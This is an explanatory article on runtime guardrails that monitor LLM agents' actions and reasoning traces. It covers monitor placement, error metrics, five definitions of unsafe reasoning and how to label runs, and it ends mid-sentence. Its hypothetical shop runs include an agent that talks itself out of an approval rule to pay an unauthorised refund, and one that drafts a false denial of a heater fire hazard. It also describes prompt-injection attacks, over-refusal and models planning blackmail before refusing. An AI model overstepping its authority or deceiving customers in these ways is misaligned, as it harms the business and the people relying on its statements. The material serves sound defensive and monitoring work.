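# Runtime guardrails that judge how a language model behaves and reasons

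## What runtime guardrails check and how their errors are counted

A runtime guardrail is a component that inspects a language-model application while it runs and can log, pause, block or escalate what it finds. These applications answer customers, search records and carry out actions such as payments. A language model's behaviour depends on text that nobody has seen before it is used, so developers can't check it in advance as well as they can check most software. Guardrails partly make up for this. The simplest ones look for banned words or malformed data. More ambitious ones judge whether the application did what its developers expected and whether its written reasoning was unsafe. Builders of these guardrails disagree about what counts as unsafe reasoning, so the same piece of work can get different verdicts.

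### The parts of an application

A language model takes in text and produces text, and the rest of an application supplies its input or acts on its output. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The user types the user prompt. Many applications also look up text, such as a help page or a customer's order record, and add this retrieved text to the model's input so that the answer can draw on it.

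The model may then write a reasoning trace (also called its chain of thought), the text it produces while working towards an answer. Users often see none of it. If the developer has connected tools, the model can also produce a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. After any reasoning and tool calls, the model writes its reply.

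An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps. A run is one attempt at a task, from the user's request to the final reply or action. The run record, which software engineers call a trace, is the stored sequence of prompts, retrieved texts, reasoning, tool calls and outputs in that run.

Guardrails are possible because the model never moves money itself. It writes a message asking for a refund, and ordinary software carries out the request. Before it does, other software can check the request and refuse it.

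### What developers can check before launch

A static check examines code and configuration without running the model. A review of permissions shows which tools and databases an agent can access. An agent with no credentials for the payroll database cannot query it, regardless of its reasoning. Scanners search source files and prompts for passwords and keys left there by mistake. A list of software versions shows whether the application relies on a library with a known flaw or on a different model from the one the team tested. Developers can also require outputs to follow a set format. For example, OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes a model's responses fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields and values.

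None of this determines what the model will do with a new input. A schema can guarantee that a refund request contains an order number and an amount, but not that the customer should get the refund. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for tool calls in general. A well-formed call can still be forbidden, because permission may depend on the current state of the database, earlier actions, what the user has seen or somebody's prior authorisation. Many of those facts arise during the run. Testing before launch helps, but customers also type inputs that the testers didn't think of.

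### Sample run A

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a support agent whose system prompt requires a human member of staff to approve refunds above $50. A customer asks why an order is late. The agent looks up the order and finds a delay at the carrier. It then writes in its reasoning trace that the approval rule is for disputed orders, that this customer disputes nothing, and that it can issue a refund without approval. It refunds $80 and tells the customer.

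Every static check passes. The agent's credential covers the refund tool, since refunds are part of its job. The source contains no stray passwords, and the software versions are current. The refund call has an order number and an amount in the right format, but the format doesn't show whether the shop's staff approved the refund. A developer could set the schema's maximum at $50, but that would also block larger refunds that staff had approved.

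A runtime guardrail has more to go on:

| Part of run A | What a guardrail could see there |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The approval rule, in the developer's words |
| User prompt | A question about a late order, with no request for money |
| Retrieved text | The order record: a carrier delay, no dispute, no approval on file |
| Reasoning trace | The agent narrowing the rule to disputed orders |
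| Tool call | A refund of $80 with no approval behind it |
| Reply | A polite and accurate message that reports the refund |

Sankar and colleagues sort policy-breaking calls into five categories, and the $80 refund falls into only one of them, because the call lacks authority. The call is valid as an invocation, and it fits the state of the order, which exists and which nobody has refunded yet. It also comes in the right sequence, since the agent read the order first, and the shop does not prohibit refunds of this size outright.

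That category was the most common in their experiments. They ran customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, using five small open models from the Qwen family. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out at least 33 database-changing calls that the policy forbade, but with one, no forbidden call went through. Of the 1,702 calls the guardrail stopped, 572 were authorisation failures, mostly changes that the customer had not confirmed or that affected something belonging to someone else.

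### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail can check the input, the retrieved text, the reasoning trace, the tool call or the reply, and what it can catch in run A depends on which of these it checks. The input shows no problem, because the customer asked an ordinary question. A check on retrieved text guards mainly against planted instructions, such as a product review that tells the agent to issue a refund, and the order record contains none. The reasoning trace is the first place where something goes wrong, and the only one that shows why. The tool call is the last point at which a guardrail can keep the $80 in the shop's account.

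*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, treats a check on the reply as the final enforcement point before the user. That makes sense when the reply itself does the harm, for example by disclosing confidential data. In run A, the refund has already been paid by the time of the reply, so the check could at most bring it to somebody's attention.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercepts tool calls instead. Its guardrails receive the agent's current plan and the proposed call with its arguments. They then pass the call, block it, or send back corrective feedback so the agent can try again. When the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who gets the full history. OpenAI likewise separates automatic guardrails from human review, which pauses a run before a side effect such as a cancellation. The shop's $50 rule requires such a pause.

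Commercial products cover the positions unevenly. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the current documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists input, retrieval, dialog, execution (tool calls) and output, and describes input and output checks as the most common. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports user input, tool call, tool response and output, though both tool positions are still in preview. Neither list includes the reasoning trace. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit comes closer to covering it. agentgateway (2026), a project for routing agent traffic, lists eight points, one of which falls after the model responds and before the application acts on the response. A reasoning check could go there if the model's supplier provides the reasoning text.

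A monitor's position also limits the information available to it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification starts each check afresh from a snapshot that the application supplies, so a policy can consult earlier tool calls or approvals only if the snapshot contains them. For run A, if the snapshot omitted the approval status, the monitor could not determine whether the $80 refund was allowed.

A guardrail can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed, and some actions never do. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including launching programs and opening network connections directly. If the shop's agent could also run a script that contacted the payment service, a check on the refund tool would not detect the request.

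However, checking outputs takes more time and computing than checking inputs because the check has to wait for the model and process more data, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), which counts both tool calls and replies as outputs.

### Three kinds of monitor

The monitor is the part of a guardrail that reads a run and returns a judgment. It can be a written rule, a guard model or an LLM judge.

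A written rule is a condition that ordinary software evaluates. For run A, the rule would block any refund over $50 that has no approval on file. It gives the same answer every time, takes very little compute, and would have stopped run A without reading the agent's reasoning. However, two $40 refunds on the same order would get past it unless it also adds up earlier refunds. LEANGUARD's rules can refer to the history of a run, and mathematical proofs support the claim that the software enforces them as written. Sankar and colleagues limit this guarantee to what gets executed. It does not cover the model's reasoning, and it is only as good as the written policy. Many system prompt instructions, such as "offer compensation only where the shop is at fault", are hard to write as rules of this kind.

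A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of categories. It can handle wording that no rule covers, but it checks only for the harms on its list. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with written criteria. A developer could give it the whole record of run A and ask whether the agent kept to the approval rule. The criteria can be anything that fits in a sentence, but the judge makes its own mistakes and may answer differently when somebody rewords the question.

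Sankar and colleagues applied both rules and a judge to the same tasks. With the rules in force, no forbidden call went through, but the judge still flagged 5.6% of episodes, compared with 9.7% without the guardrail. Some of these flags may reflect requirements that the rules leave out, and others may be errors. The judge can miss evidence that the rules check, and it was also one of the five models under test, so it graded some of its own work. The researchers treat the judge's figures as approximate.

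Developers often combine these kinds of guardrail. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) first checks each proposed action against written rules and calls an LLM judge only when the rules don't settle the case. It returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, and sends the action to review if it can't reach the judge.

### NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for much of the work on runtime guardrails. One was *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit in which developers write dialogue rules in a small language called Colang. A language model first restates the user's message as a short standard phrase. The toolkit matches that phrase against the developer's rules to choose the next step, and the model then writes a reply that fits. For example, a bank's chatbot can deflect questions about politics. The three chained calls took about three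 times as long as a plain reply and cost about three times as much. Separate moderation checks, an early form of LLM judge, ask a language model one yes-or-no question about the user's message and another about the reply. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a seven-billion-parameter guard model on prompts and replies that an in-house team had labelled under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The model judges prompts and replies as separate tasks. In their example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

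Nothing in run A fits any of the six categories. The question and reply are harmless, and an $80 refund for a late parcel is not a crime. Developers can swap in other categories, but the model would still read only the conversation, which does not show whether a member of staff approved the payment. The safety checks that came with the NeMo toolkit in 2023 had the same limit, since they covered factual support, invented facts and harmful messages. Neither system examined the reasoning trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, cites both systems and argues that agents with tools also need checks on the state of the run and on the arguments and effects of each call.

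### Counting the errors

A monitor can miss an unsafe run or flag a safe one. Suppose that a shop collects 1,000 runs, that reviewers have established which are truly unsafe, and that a monitor then goes through all of them. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

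Recall is the share of truly unsafe runs that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe runs that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly unsafe, 80 of 170, or about 47%, so more than half of the alarms are false. The base rate is the share of all runs that are truly unsafe, 10% here. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

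F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this monitor it comes to about 0.59. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a low value on either ingredient drags the result down.

Accuracy, the share of runs that the monitor gets right, can be very misleading. This monitor is right 890 times in 1,000, but one that never flagged anything would be right 900 times. Yang reports 95% accuracy for *AgentTrust* on an in-house set of 300 scenarios, but that figure alone does not show how many of the errors were missed dangers and how many were false alarms.

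The NeMo figures are more informative. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts, the toolkit with both moderation checks blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts (its recall) and 2% of the helpful ones (its false positive rate). These rates imply a precision of about 98% on this test set, but precision would be lower if harmful prompts were rarer. The underlying model blocked 93% of the harmful prompts without any guardrail, so the checks raised recall by only about 6 percentage points.

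Inan and colleagues report a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Llama Guard gives a probability that a text is unsafe, and the user chooses how high it must be for the text to be flagged. Each threshold has its own precision and recall, and the curve plots these pairs. The area under it summarises performance across all thresholds, with 1 as the best possible value. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set whose labels follow another definition of harmful content. The two scores are not enough to tell how much of the drop comes from harder examples and how much from the change of definition.

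The same problem arises with actions. Sankar and colleagues also tested their guardrail on DTap, a benchmark of attacks that feed malicious instructions to agents, with an agent that was allowed to read records but not change them. With the guardrail, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it did not fall in telecom, where those tasks required no changes to records. The refusals were correct under the policy, but a user who needed the change would count them as false alarms. Run A could be disputed in a similar way, because a shop manager who would have approved the $80 anyway might well put it in the table's "truly safe" row.

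## Five ways to define unsafe reasoning

Whether the $80 refund in run A belongs in the "truly unsafe" row depends on what the reviewers mean by unsafe. Researchers and builders use at least five working definitions of unsafe reasoning. On these definitions, reasoning is unsafe if:

1. it contains hazardous content (the content definition);
2. it helps bring about harm (the harm definition);
3. its inference is defective (the inference definition);
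4. it departs from the user's task or the agent's authority (the task definition);
5. it makes a prohibited state likely (the state definition).

Each definition calls for different evidence, so a monitor built for one of them often can't apply another.

### Four more runs at the shop

Four more hypothetical runs, with the same shop and the same agent, help to separate the definitions.

In run B, a customer again asks about a late order. In its reasoning trace, the agent considers whether the approval rule covers only disputed orders, which would let it refund $80 immediately. It rereads the rule, finds no exception for undisputed orders, and tells the customer about the delay without issuing a refund.

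In run C, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The parcel leaves on 28 March and delivery takes five days. The agent counts the day of dispatch as the first of the five and promises 1 April instead of the correct date, 2 April.

In run D, a supervisor asks for a summary of the night's messages. One customer has threatened to come to the warehouse and hurt whoever packed his order. The agent repeats the threat in its trace, works out which order it concerns, and includes the threat in the summary.

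In run E, customers want to know whether a heater is safe. The agent retrieves the shop's own test report, which shows that the heater can overheat and start a fire. A manager orders the agent to draft a reply saying that the shop knows of no fault. The agent notes the report and the order and writes the draft, which nobody has sent yet.

### Hazardous content

A monitor that applies the content definition needs only the text of the trace and a list of forbidden topics. Llama Guard works this way on prompts and replies. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to traces, with nine risk categories ranging from hate speech to reckless financial advice. In one example, a user asks how to get mace, a self-defence spray, past airport security. The model refuses, but its trace has already described ways to hide the spray.

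That example is also the best argument for the definition, because instructions for hiding a weapon are useful to anyone who can read them, even if a refusal follows. The definition is also easy to apply, since the monitor doesn't need the application's rules or the state of its database.

But a warning or a police report can use the same words as a threat. The agent in run D did its job properly but would still be flagged. Wu and colleagues describe a similar error with real text, in which one guard model mistook a harmless overview of investment products for unqualified financial advice. Run A passes because refunds aren't on the list.

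### Help towards harm

Under the harm definition, whether a piece of reasoning is unsafe depends on what it does, so a monitor has to see where the reasoning leads. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence of a trace by its role. A remark that something is illegal counts as real caution if it comes before a refusal, but as cover if it comes before harmful help.

The classification rule in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is strict on the same point. It counts a sentence as safety-aware only if the sentence recognises that the request is illegal or harmful and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or steer towards something safer. Calling the request illegal or harmful is not enough if the model could still go on with the harmful plan.

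A live guardrail can't always wait for the outcome. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) therefore prompts its judge to predict from the reasoning whether the final reply would be harmful, and not to rate the reasoning itself.

The harm definition's strength is that it matches what people worry about. It allows the summary in run D, which helps staff protect themselves, and flags the draft in run E, which could leave customers with a dangerous heater.

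Defining unsafe reasoning as reasoning that helps cause harm goes wrong when the agent cannot know what its help is for. Suppose a customer asks for the delivery slot of a gift she has sent to a friend. The agent makes every check the shop requires and gives her the slot, and she uses it to stalk the friend. The definition counts the agent's reasoning as unsafe, even though a reviewer who read the whole run could find nothing wrong with it. A builder can avoid this by counting only foreseeable harm, but then reviewers have to agree on what the agent should have foreseen. They also have to agree on what counts as harm, since some would include an $80 loss to the shop and others would include only injury to people.

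### Defective inference

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, set out the inference definition formally. A model receives a query *q* and writes a chain *C* = ⟨*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, *a*⟩, in which each *s* is a step of reasoning and *a* is the final answer. The chain is safe with respect to *q* if and only if it has three properties:

- Logical consistency (P1): every step fits the conditions stated in *q* and all the steps before it, with no contradiction, unsupported inference or invalid transition.
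- Computational efficiency (P2): the number of steps, *n*, stays within a bound suited to the complexity of *q*, with no repetitive or purposeless steps.
- Manipulation resistance (P3): the chain reflects the model's own faithful inference from *q*, and no planted content has diverted it towards an outcome that an attacker chose. The planted content might sit in the input, in retrieved text or in an intermediate step.

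A single bad step is enough to make the whole chain unsafe. Wang and colleagues sort the failures into nine error types, according to the stage at which they occur:

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input parsing | Misinterpretation | The model works from a plausible but wrong reading of the query |
| Input parsing | Missing constraints | It drops a condition that the query states |
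| Input parsing | Symbol mapping error | It ties a word or entity in the query to the wrong logical or mathematical term |
| Execution | Logical fallacy | It uses an invalid form of argument |
| Execution | Calculation error | It makes a numerical or procedural slip |
| Execution | Inconsistency | It contradicts one of its own steps |
| Process management | Reasoning loop | It repeats nearly the same steps without getting closer to an answer |
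| Process management | Goal deviation | It follows tangents or loses sight of the objective |
| Process management | Premature conclusion | It gives an answer without the steps needed to support it |

Loops and goal deviation violate the efficiency property, and the other seven error types violate logical consistency. Manipulation has no error type of its own because an attack can produce any of the nine.

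The argument for this definition is that a content filter will miss reasoning that goes badly wrong while every sentence looks innocent. To see how often the errors occur, Wang and colleagues had people annotate 4,155 reasoning chains, some from ordinary problem solving and most from four kinds of attack, and found all nine types. On Omni-MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, logical fallacies made up 34.6% of the ordinary errors, calculation errors 25.2%, and process management errors at most 1.7%. By contrast, BadChain, an attack that plants corrupted worked examples in the prompt, mainly caused goal deviation (60.8% of errors), and Deadlock, which uses crafted input to trap a model in repetition, mainly caused loops (69.6%).

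Wang and colleagues conclude that process management errors are a strong sign of an attack. That may hold for the questions they used, which were mostly maths problems, with some reading and general-knowledge questions. An agent handling a long customer complaint has more opportunities to drift off task without being attacked.

The manipulation property is hard to check because it concerns the cause of the reasoning, which may not be visible in the text. One of the four attacks plants a wrong answer in the prompt before the model starts. Calculation errors made up 48.7% of the errors that followed, but they are also common when nobody interferes. A reader who sees only a wrong sum therefore can't tell whether the model was manipulated.

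The same problem could arise in the shop if an attacker wrote in a product review that the approval rule covers only disputed orders, and the agent repeated this as its own view. The trace could match run A's word for word. To find the manipulation, a monitor would need to see the retrieved review as well as the trace. It might also need a second run without the review, to check whether the agent reaches the same conclusion. Even this comparison would be weak evidence, since a model can answer the same input differently each time.

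The builder also has to work out details of the other two properties. Wang and colleagues give no formula for the bound on length, so the builder has to choose one. Read literally, P1 classifies a trace as unsafe even if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. The prompt for their own monitor relaxes this by allowing guesses and questions, as long as the model doesn't present them as settled conclusions.

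Under this definition, "unsafe" differs from "dangerous" in two ways. A wrong sum is unsafe, however little depends on it. The definition also doesn't cover a coherent plan to do harm, so the reasoning in run E passes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second point, treating reasoning safety and content safety as separate dimensions and recommending that both be checked.

### Departure from the task or from authority

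Under the task definition, a monitor needs the user's request, the permissions in the system prompt, a record of who has approved what, and the agent's proposed actions. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents uses this definition. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) build an authority check into the software that carries out an agent's actions. The model attaches a written justification to each action it proposes, and the software compares the proposal with policy and with the actual state of the system, which the model may have wrong. In one of their examples, an agent misjudges its situation and proposes a correctly formed command that would shut down a critical database server.

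This definition suits agents in business because much of the damage they can do comes from ordinary operations, such as the refund in run A. A list of dangerous topics or a check on arithmetic would not reveal that nobody had approved the refund.

A builder has to check both whether an action is part of the task and whether the agent has the authority to take it, because an action can pass one check and fail the other. If a customer asks for an $80 refund and the agent pays it without approval, the agent has done the task but exceeded its authority. An agent with permission to edit addresses goes outside the task if it tidies up a customer's address while answering a question about delivery.

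Run E shows the definition's main weakness. The agent did the task the manager set, so if the manager's instruction is enough to authorise the draft, the definition counts the reasoning as safe. Worse, if the agent had refused to write the denial, it would have departed from its task, and the monitor would have flagged the refusal. The shop can prevent this with a rule that outranks the manager, such as a ban on false statements about product safety, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

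### A likely prohibited state

For the state definition, the builder lists situations that must not occur, such as "more than $50 refunded with no approval on file". A step of reasoning is unsafe if it makes one of them too likely:

P(prohibited state is reached | the run so far) > θ

The builder chooses the threshold θ. The monitor needs the current state of the run, the list, and enough past runs to estimate the probability. Pro2Guard takes this approach. According to He and Yu, it models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

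In an invented example, the shop's agent looked up a late, undisputed order in 200 past runs, and 4 of them (2%) ended in an unapproved refund. In 50 of the 200 runs, including all 4 that ended in an unapproved refund, the agent also questioned the approval rule in its trace. The estimated risk therefore rises to 8% when the agent questions the rule. With θ at 5%, the monitor would step in at that point, before the agent called the refund tool.

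The definition's appeal is that early warning, which the monitor can give without interpreting anybody's motives. However, the monitor would also have stepped in on 46 runs, including Run B, that were going to end properly. The definition also depends on a complete list of prohibited states and a relevant history of past runs. A false statement about a heater is a prohibited state only if somebody has listed it, and past runs are little help when an agent gets into trouble in a way no agent has before.

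### Five verdicts on five runs

The table shows what each definition implies for each run, assuming the monitor applies it without error. The content list contains the usual harm categories, which the monitor applies literally. The only prohibited state is an unapproved refund above $50.

| Run | Content | Harm | Inference | Task | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays an unapproved refund | Safe | Unsafe if the shop's loss counts | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
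| B: considers the refund and rejects it | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe midway, safe at the end |
| C: miscounts a delivery date | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| D: summarises a threat | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| E: drafts a denial of a known defect | Depends on the list | Unsafe | Safe | Depends on who can authorise it | Safe |

The content definition is the only one that Run A certainly passes. The verdict under the inference definition depends on counting the system prompt as part of the query. The agent has misinterpreted a condition of *q* if *q* is the approval rule plus the customer's question. If *q* is only the customer's question, the misreading doesn't contradict anything in it, although the refund still strays from the question.

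All five definitions agree on run B once the run is over. They differ during the run because a forecast has to be made before the agent's decision is known. The inference verdict also depends on wording. The agent raised the narrower reading of the rule as a question. If the agent had stated that reading as a fact and then withdrawn it, the trace would contain a contradiction and would be unsafe if P1 is taken literally.

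Run C fails only the inference definition. The agent answered the question it was asked and stayed within its authority, but got the date wrong by a day. If the parcel contained medicine that somebody needed on 1 April, the run could also fail the harm definition, even though the trace would be the same.

Run D fails only the content definition, because the trace contains a violent threat. A better guard model might recognise that the agent is reporting someone else's words. It would then be judging the text's purpose, which is close to applying the harm definition.

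The five definitions disagree most about run E. The agent reasons that there is a defect and the manager wants a denial, so it writes one. That conclusion follows from its premises, so the inference definition gives no reason to object. Under the harm definition, the draft is unsafe because customers who believe it may keep using the heater, though a builder who counts only harm that has already happened would not call it unsafe before somebody sends it. Under the content definition, the verdict depends on whether the list of categories covers deception that endangers people. Llama Guard's original six categories have no obvious place for it, while the nine in *TRACE* include conduct that could endanger physical health. The verdict under the task definition depends on the limits of the manager's authority, and the verdict under the state definition would change if the shop added false safety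 statements to its list.

These disagreements affect any monitor's score. If the shop adopts the harm definition and counts its own losses, runs A and E are unsafe. A monitor that applies the inference definition perfectly would flag A and C, so its recall and precision would both be 50%.

### Thinking about harm when none follows

The agent in run B rejected the refund, and the model in the airport example refused the request. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning like this is unsafe even when it ends in a refusal.

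In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) treat harmful reasoning as unsafe even when the answer is a refusal. They are most concerned about traces that users can see or that other agents take as input. They gave harmful requests from two public test sets to a small open reasoning model and used GPT-4o to judge each trace and each answer separately. Unsafe reasoning appeared with a safe answer in 25.2% of responses on StrongREJECT and 15.0% on JBB-Behaviors. These numbers are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 85% of traces in a separate check of 100 responses.

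The training method that Yun and colleagues propose includes a joint score for each response, equal to the lower of its two safety scores:

joint score = min(reasoning score, answer score)

A perfect refusal that follows a harmful trace therefore gets a low joint score.

Their data also support a second argument, that unsafe reasoning is a warning sign of an unsafe answer. On StrongREJECT, 52.1% of responses were unsafe in both reasoning and answer, and about two thirds of the unsafe traces led to an unsafe answer, compared with only about 6% of the safe traces. But every prompt was a harmful request, so the ratio may not hold for a shop's ordinary traffic.

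Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, take the opposite view. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous. A model that shuts down every alarming interpretation of a request can't compare it with the innocent ones, and so it refuses when it could have helped. They therefore trained a small model, SEAR, to explore harmful reasoning and still give a safe answer. For a harmful prompt, with trace *z* and answer *y*, the reward was:

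reward = min(harm score of *z*, 0.3) + (1 − harm score of *y*)

The cap of 0.3 limits how much the model can gain from a more harmful trace. The first term applies to the trace and the second to the answer.

SEAR scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attack and willingness to answer harmless prompts, where 1 is perfect. A comparison model rewarded only for the safety of its answers scored 0.892. SEAR also recovered better when Kim and Kumar replaced the start of its trace with harmful text. Its answers then scored 0.901 for safety on one test set, while the comparison model's scored 0.869.

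Some further evidence suggests that refusing without thinking causes problems. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a comparison with a method that trains models to refuse harmful prompts immediately, after a fixed placeholder that contains no actual reasoning. One very small model trained this way refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to look unsafe.

This evidence supports deliberation more clearly than it supports harmful deliberation. The *ThinkSafe* comparison concerns models that barely deliberate. SEAR's gains are modest and come from one small model, and Kim and Kumar accept that other kinds of exploration might work better than following the most harmful path. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with blackmail, and the model plans the blackmail for several sentences before it refuses, although the request had no innocent reading to discover. An earlier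 version of their training also made the reasoning far more harmful than it needed to be, even on harmless prompts, and made the answers to those prompts less helpful.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, raise a different doubt, about whether the written deliberation decides anything. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, on the first token of the trace. It predicted whether each of four open models would eventually refuse or comply, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they cut traces off after the first 20% and had the models produce several answers from the same beginning, the answers mostly agreed. About 74% of the apparent deliberation in the text came when the outcome was already nearly settled. Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most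 30% of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

If Ri and colleagues are right, much of the harmful deliberation in existing models isn't needed for a sound refusal. This is compatible with the work of Kim and Kumar, who also found that existing models use reasoning to approve decisions they have already made, and who designed SEAR's training to change that. The four models in the probe experiment had no such training.

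Much of the dispute depends on who reads the trace. If users or other agents can read it, the trace itself can cause harm whatever the final answer is, and Yun and colleagues are right to treat it as an output. If only the guardrail reads it, harmful text is at most a warning, and the main concern is how much harm comes from acting on a false one. Stopping a model that was about to refuse a request for blackmail does almost no harm, since the user would have received a refusal anyway. Stopping run B does more harm, because the agent was about to answer a customer's ordinary question and keep to the rule.

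### Choosing and combining definitions

A builder can choose a definition by starting from the losses that the application could cause. At the shop, money might go out without approval, which calls for the task and state definitions. Customers might receive wrong dates, so an inference check is worthwhile on dates and prices that go into a reply, though probably not on every step of every trace. Hazardous text matters where it reaches someone who could misuse it, so the shop could run a content check on replies to customers but not on the supervisor's summaries. Run E needs the harm definition, with criteria that the manager who gives the orders can't rewrite.

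The available evidence limits which definitions a guardrail can apply. If the model's supplier hides the trace, nobody can check its content or its inferences directly. Task and state checks can still use the request, the tool calls and the approval records.

Most applications will need more than one definition, and how the definitions are combined matters as much as which are chosen. If the shop acted only when all five definitions classified a run as unsafe, it would act on none of the five runs. If it acted whenever any one of them did, it would stop every run, including B midway. Acting on any single flag also increases false alarms. If each of five monitors wrongly flags 5% of safe runs and their errors are independent, at least one monitor will flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the safe runs.

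He and Yu combine two checks and let an action proceed only if it passes both:

approval = policy check AND consistency check

The policy check is their authority check, and the consistency check tests whether the action fits the agent's written justification and what the agent could see. In tests of their prototype for cloud infrastructure, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and the consistency check caught the remaining 7%. He and Yu work for OpenKedge, whose software they were testing, and the figures come from their own benchmark.

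Run A shows why the two checks can't replace each other. If the agent's reading of the rule were correct, an undisputed order would need no approval, so the refund fits the agent's justification. A consistency check could therefore let the refund through, and only the policy check would block it.

A builder can also keep the verdicts separate and give each its own response. A content flag might hide the trace from the user and let the run continue. An arithmetic flag might send the date back for recalculation, and a missing approval might hold the refund until a staff member reviews it. For run E, the shop has to decide in advance which definition takes precedence when they conflict. It also has to send the draft to someone other than the manager who ordered it.

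## Turning a definition into labels that people agree on

To test or train a monitor, a builder needs runs labelled safe or unsafe. A definition alone isn't enough for people to label them consistently. Suppose the shop asks three people whether the agent in run A exceeded its authority. One might judge the sentence where the agent talks itself out of the approval rule, another the $80 refund, and a third the whole run. A labelling guide specifies in advance what to judge, so that different people give the same material the same label.

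### What goes into a labelling guide

The guide first has to specify which piece of a run gets a label. This unit can be a sentence, a step such as one tool call, or the whole run. Labels on whole runs are enough to count how often an agent goes wrong, but not to find where a monitor should have stepped in. Labelling each sentence makes it possible to find that point, but takes much more work.

Labellers sometimes judge a different part of the conversation from the one they were asked to judge. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied a public set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The labellers were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some consistently marked conversations as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely.

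The guide also specifies what the labeller sees. For run A, that must include the system prompt and the approval records, because without them the refund looks normal. Other information can bias the labeller. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, hid the model's name, the automated scores and the other labeller's judgments from each labeller. It also had a separate label for actions that merely failed, so that labellers wouldn't mistake incompetence for caution.

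Examples show where the boundary of a definition lies. Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems for other businesses, has a red team that poses as troublesome users and attackers. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, the team starts each project by writing a "harm taxonomy" of around 15 categories. Some are general, such as violence, and others are specific to the client, such as bad legal advice. For each category, the team writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output.

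OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives similar advice to developers, who write the policy that this open model uses to classify text. It recommends including four to six short examples from near the policy's boundary, some that break the policy and some that don't. It also warns against words like "generally" and "usually". If a policy says that large refunds usually need approval, a labeller can't tell whether a particular large refund does.

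Sometimes two labels fit the same unit, so the guide has to say which takes precedence. It also needs a procedure for when labellers disagree. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had three people label each item and sent unresolved cases to reviewers. They stored the reviewers' decision separately from the original labels, which is good practice because a final label alone doesn't show how much the labellers disagreed.

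Finally, labellers need a way to answer "cannot tell". Otherwise they have to guess, and nobody can later distinguish the guesses from real judgments. *DreamGuard* (2026) labels the first hazardous step in each unsafe run, meaning the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if carried out. When the record doesn't show which step that was, the run keeps its overall label but doesn't count towards scores for timing.

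Researchers often remove unclear cases. Shang and colleagues dropped eight of 251 items, four of them because the user's request was unclear. *LPS-Bench* (2026) had two people label 216 runs and excluded the six on which they disagreed before scoring an automated judge. A deployed monitor can't skip such cases, so a score that leaves them out probably overstates how well it will perform. Builders should at least report how many cases they removed.

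### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two people label 100 runs, with these invented results:

| | Second person: unsafe | Second person: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First person: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 runs, which sounds good. But if each had simply handed out 10 "unsafe" labels at random, they would both have said "unsafe" about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both "safe" about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers got beyond that:

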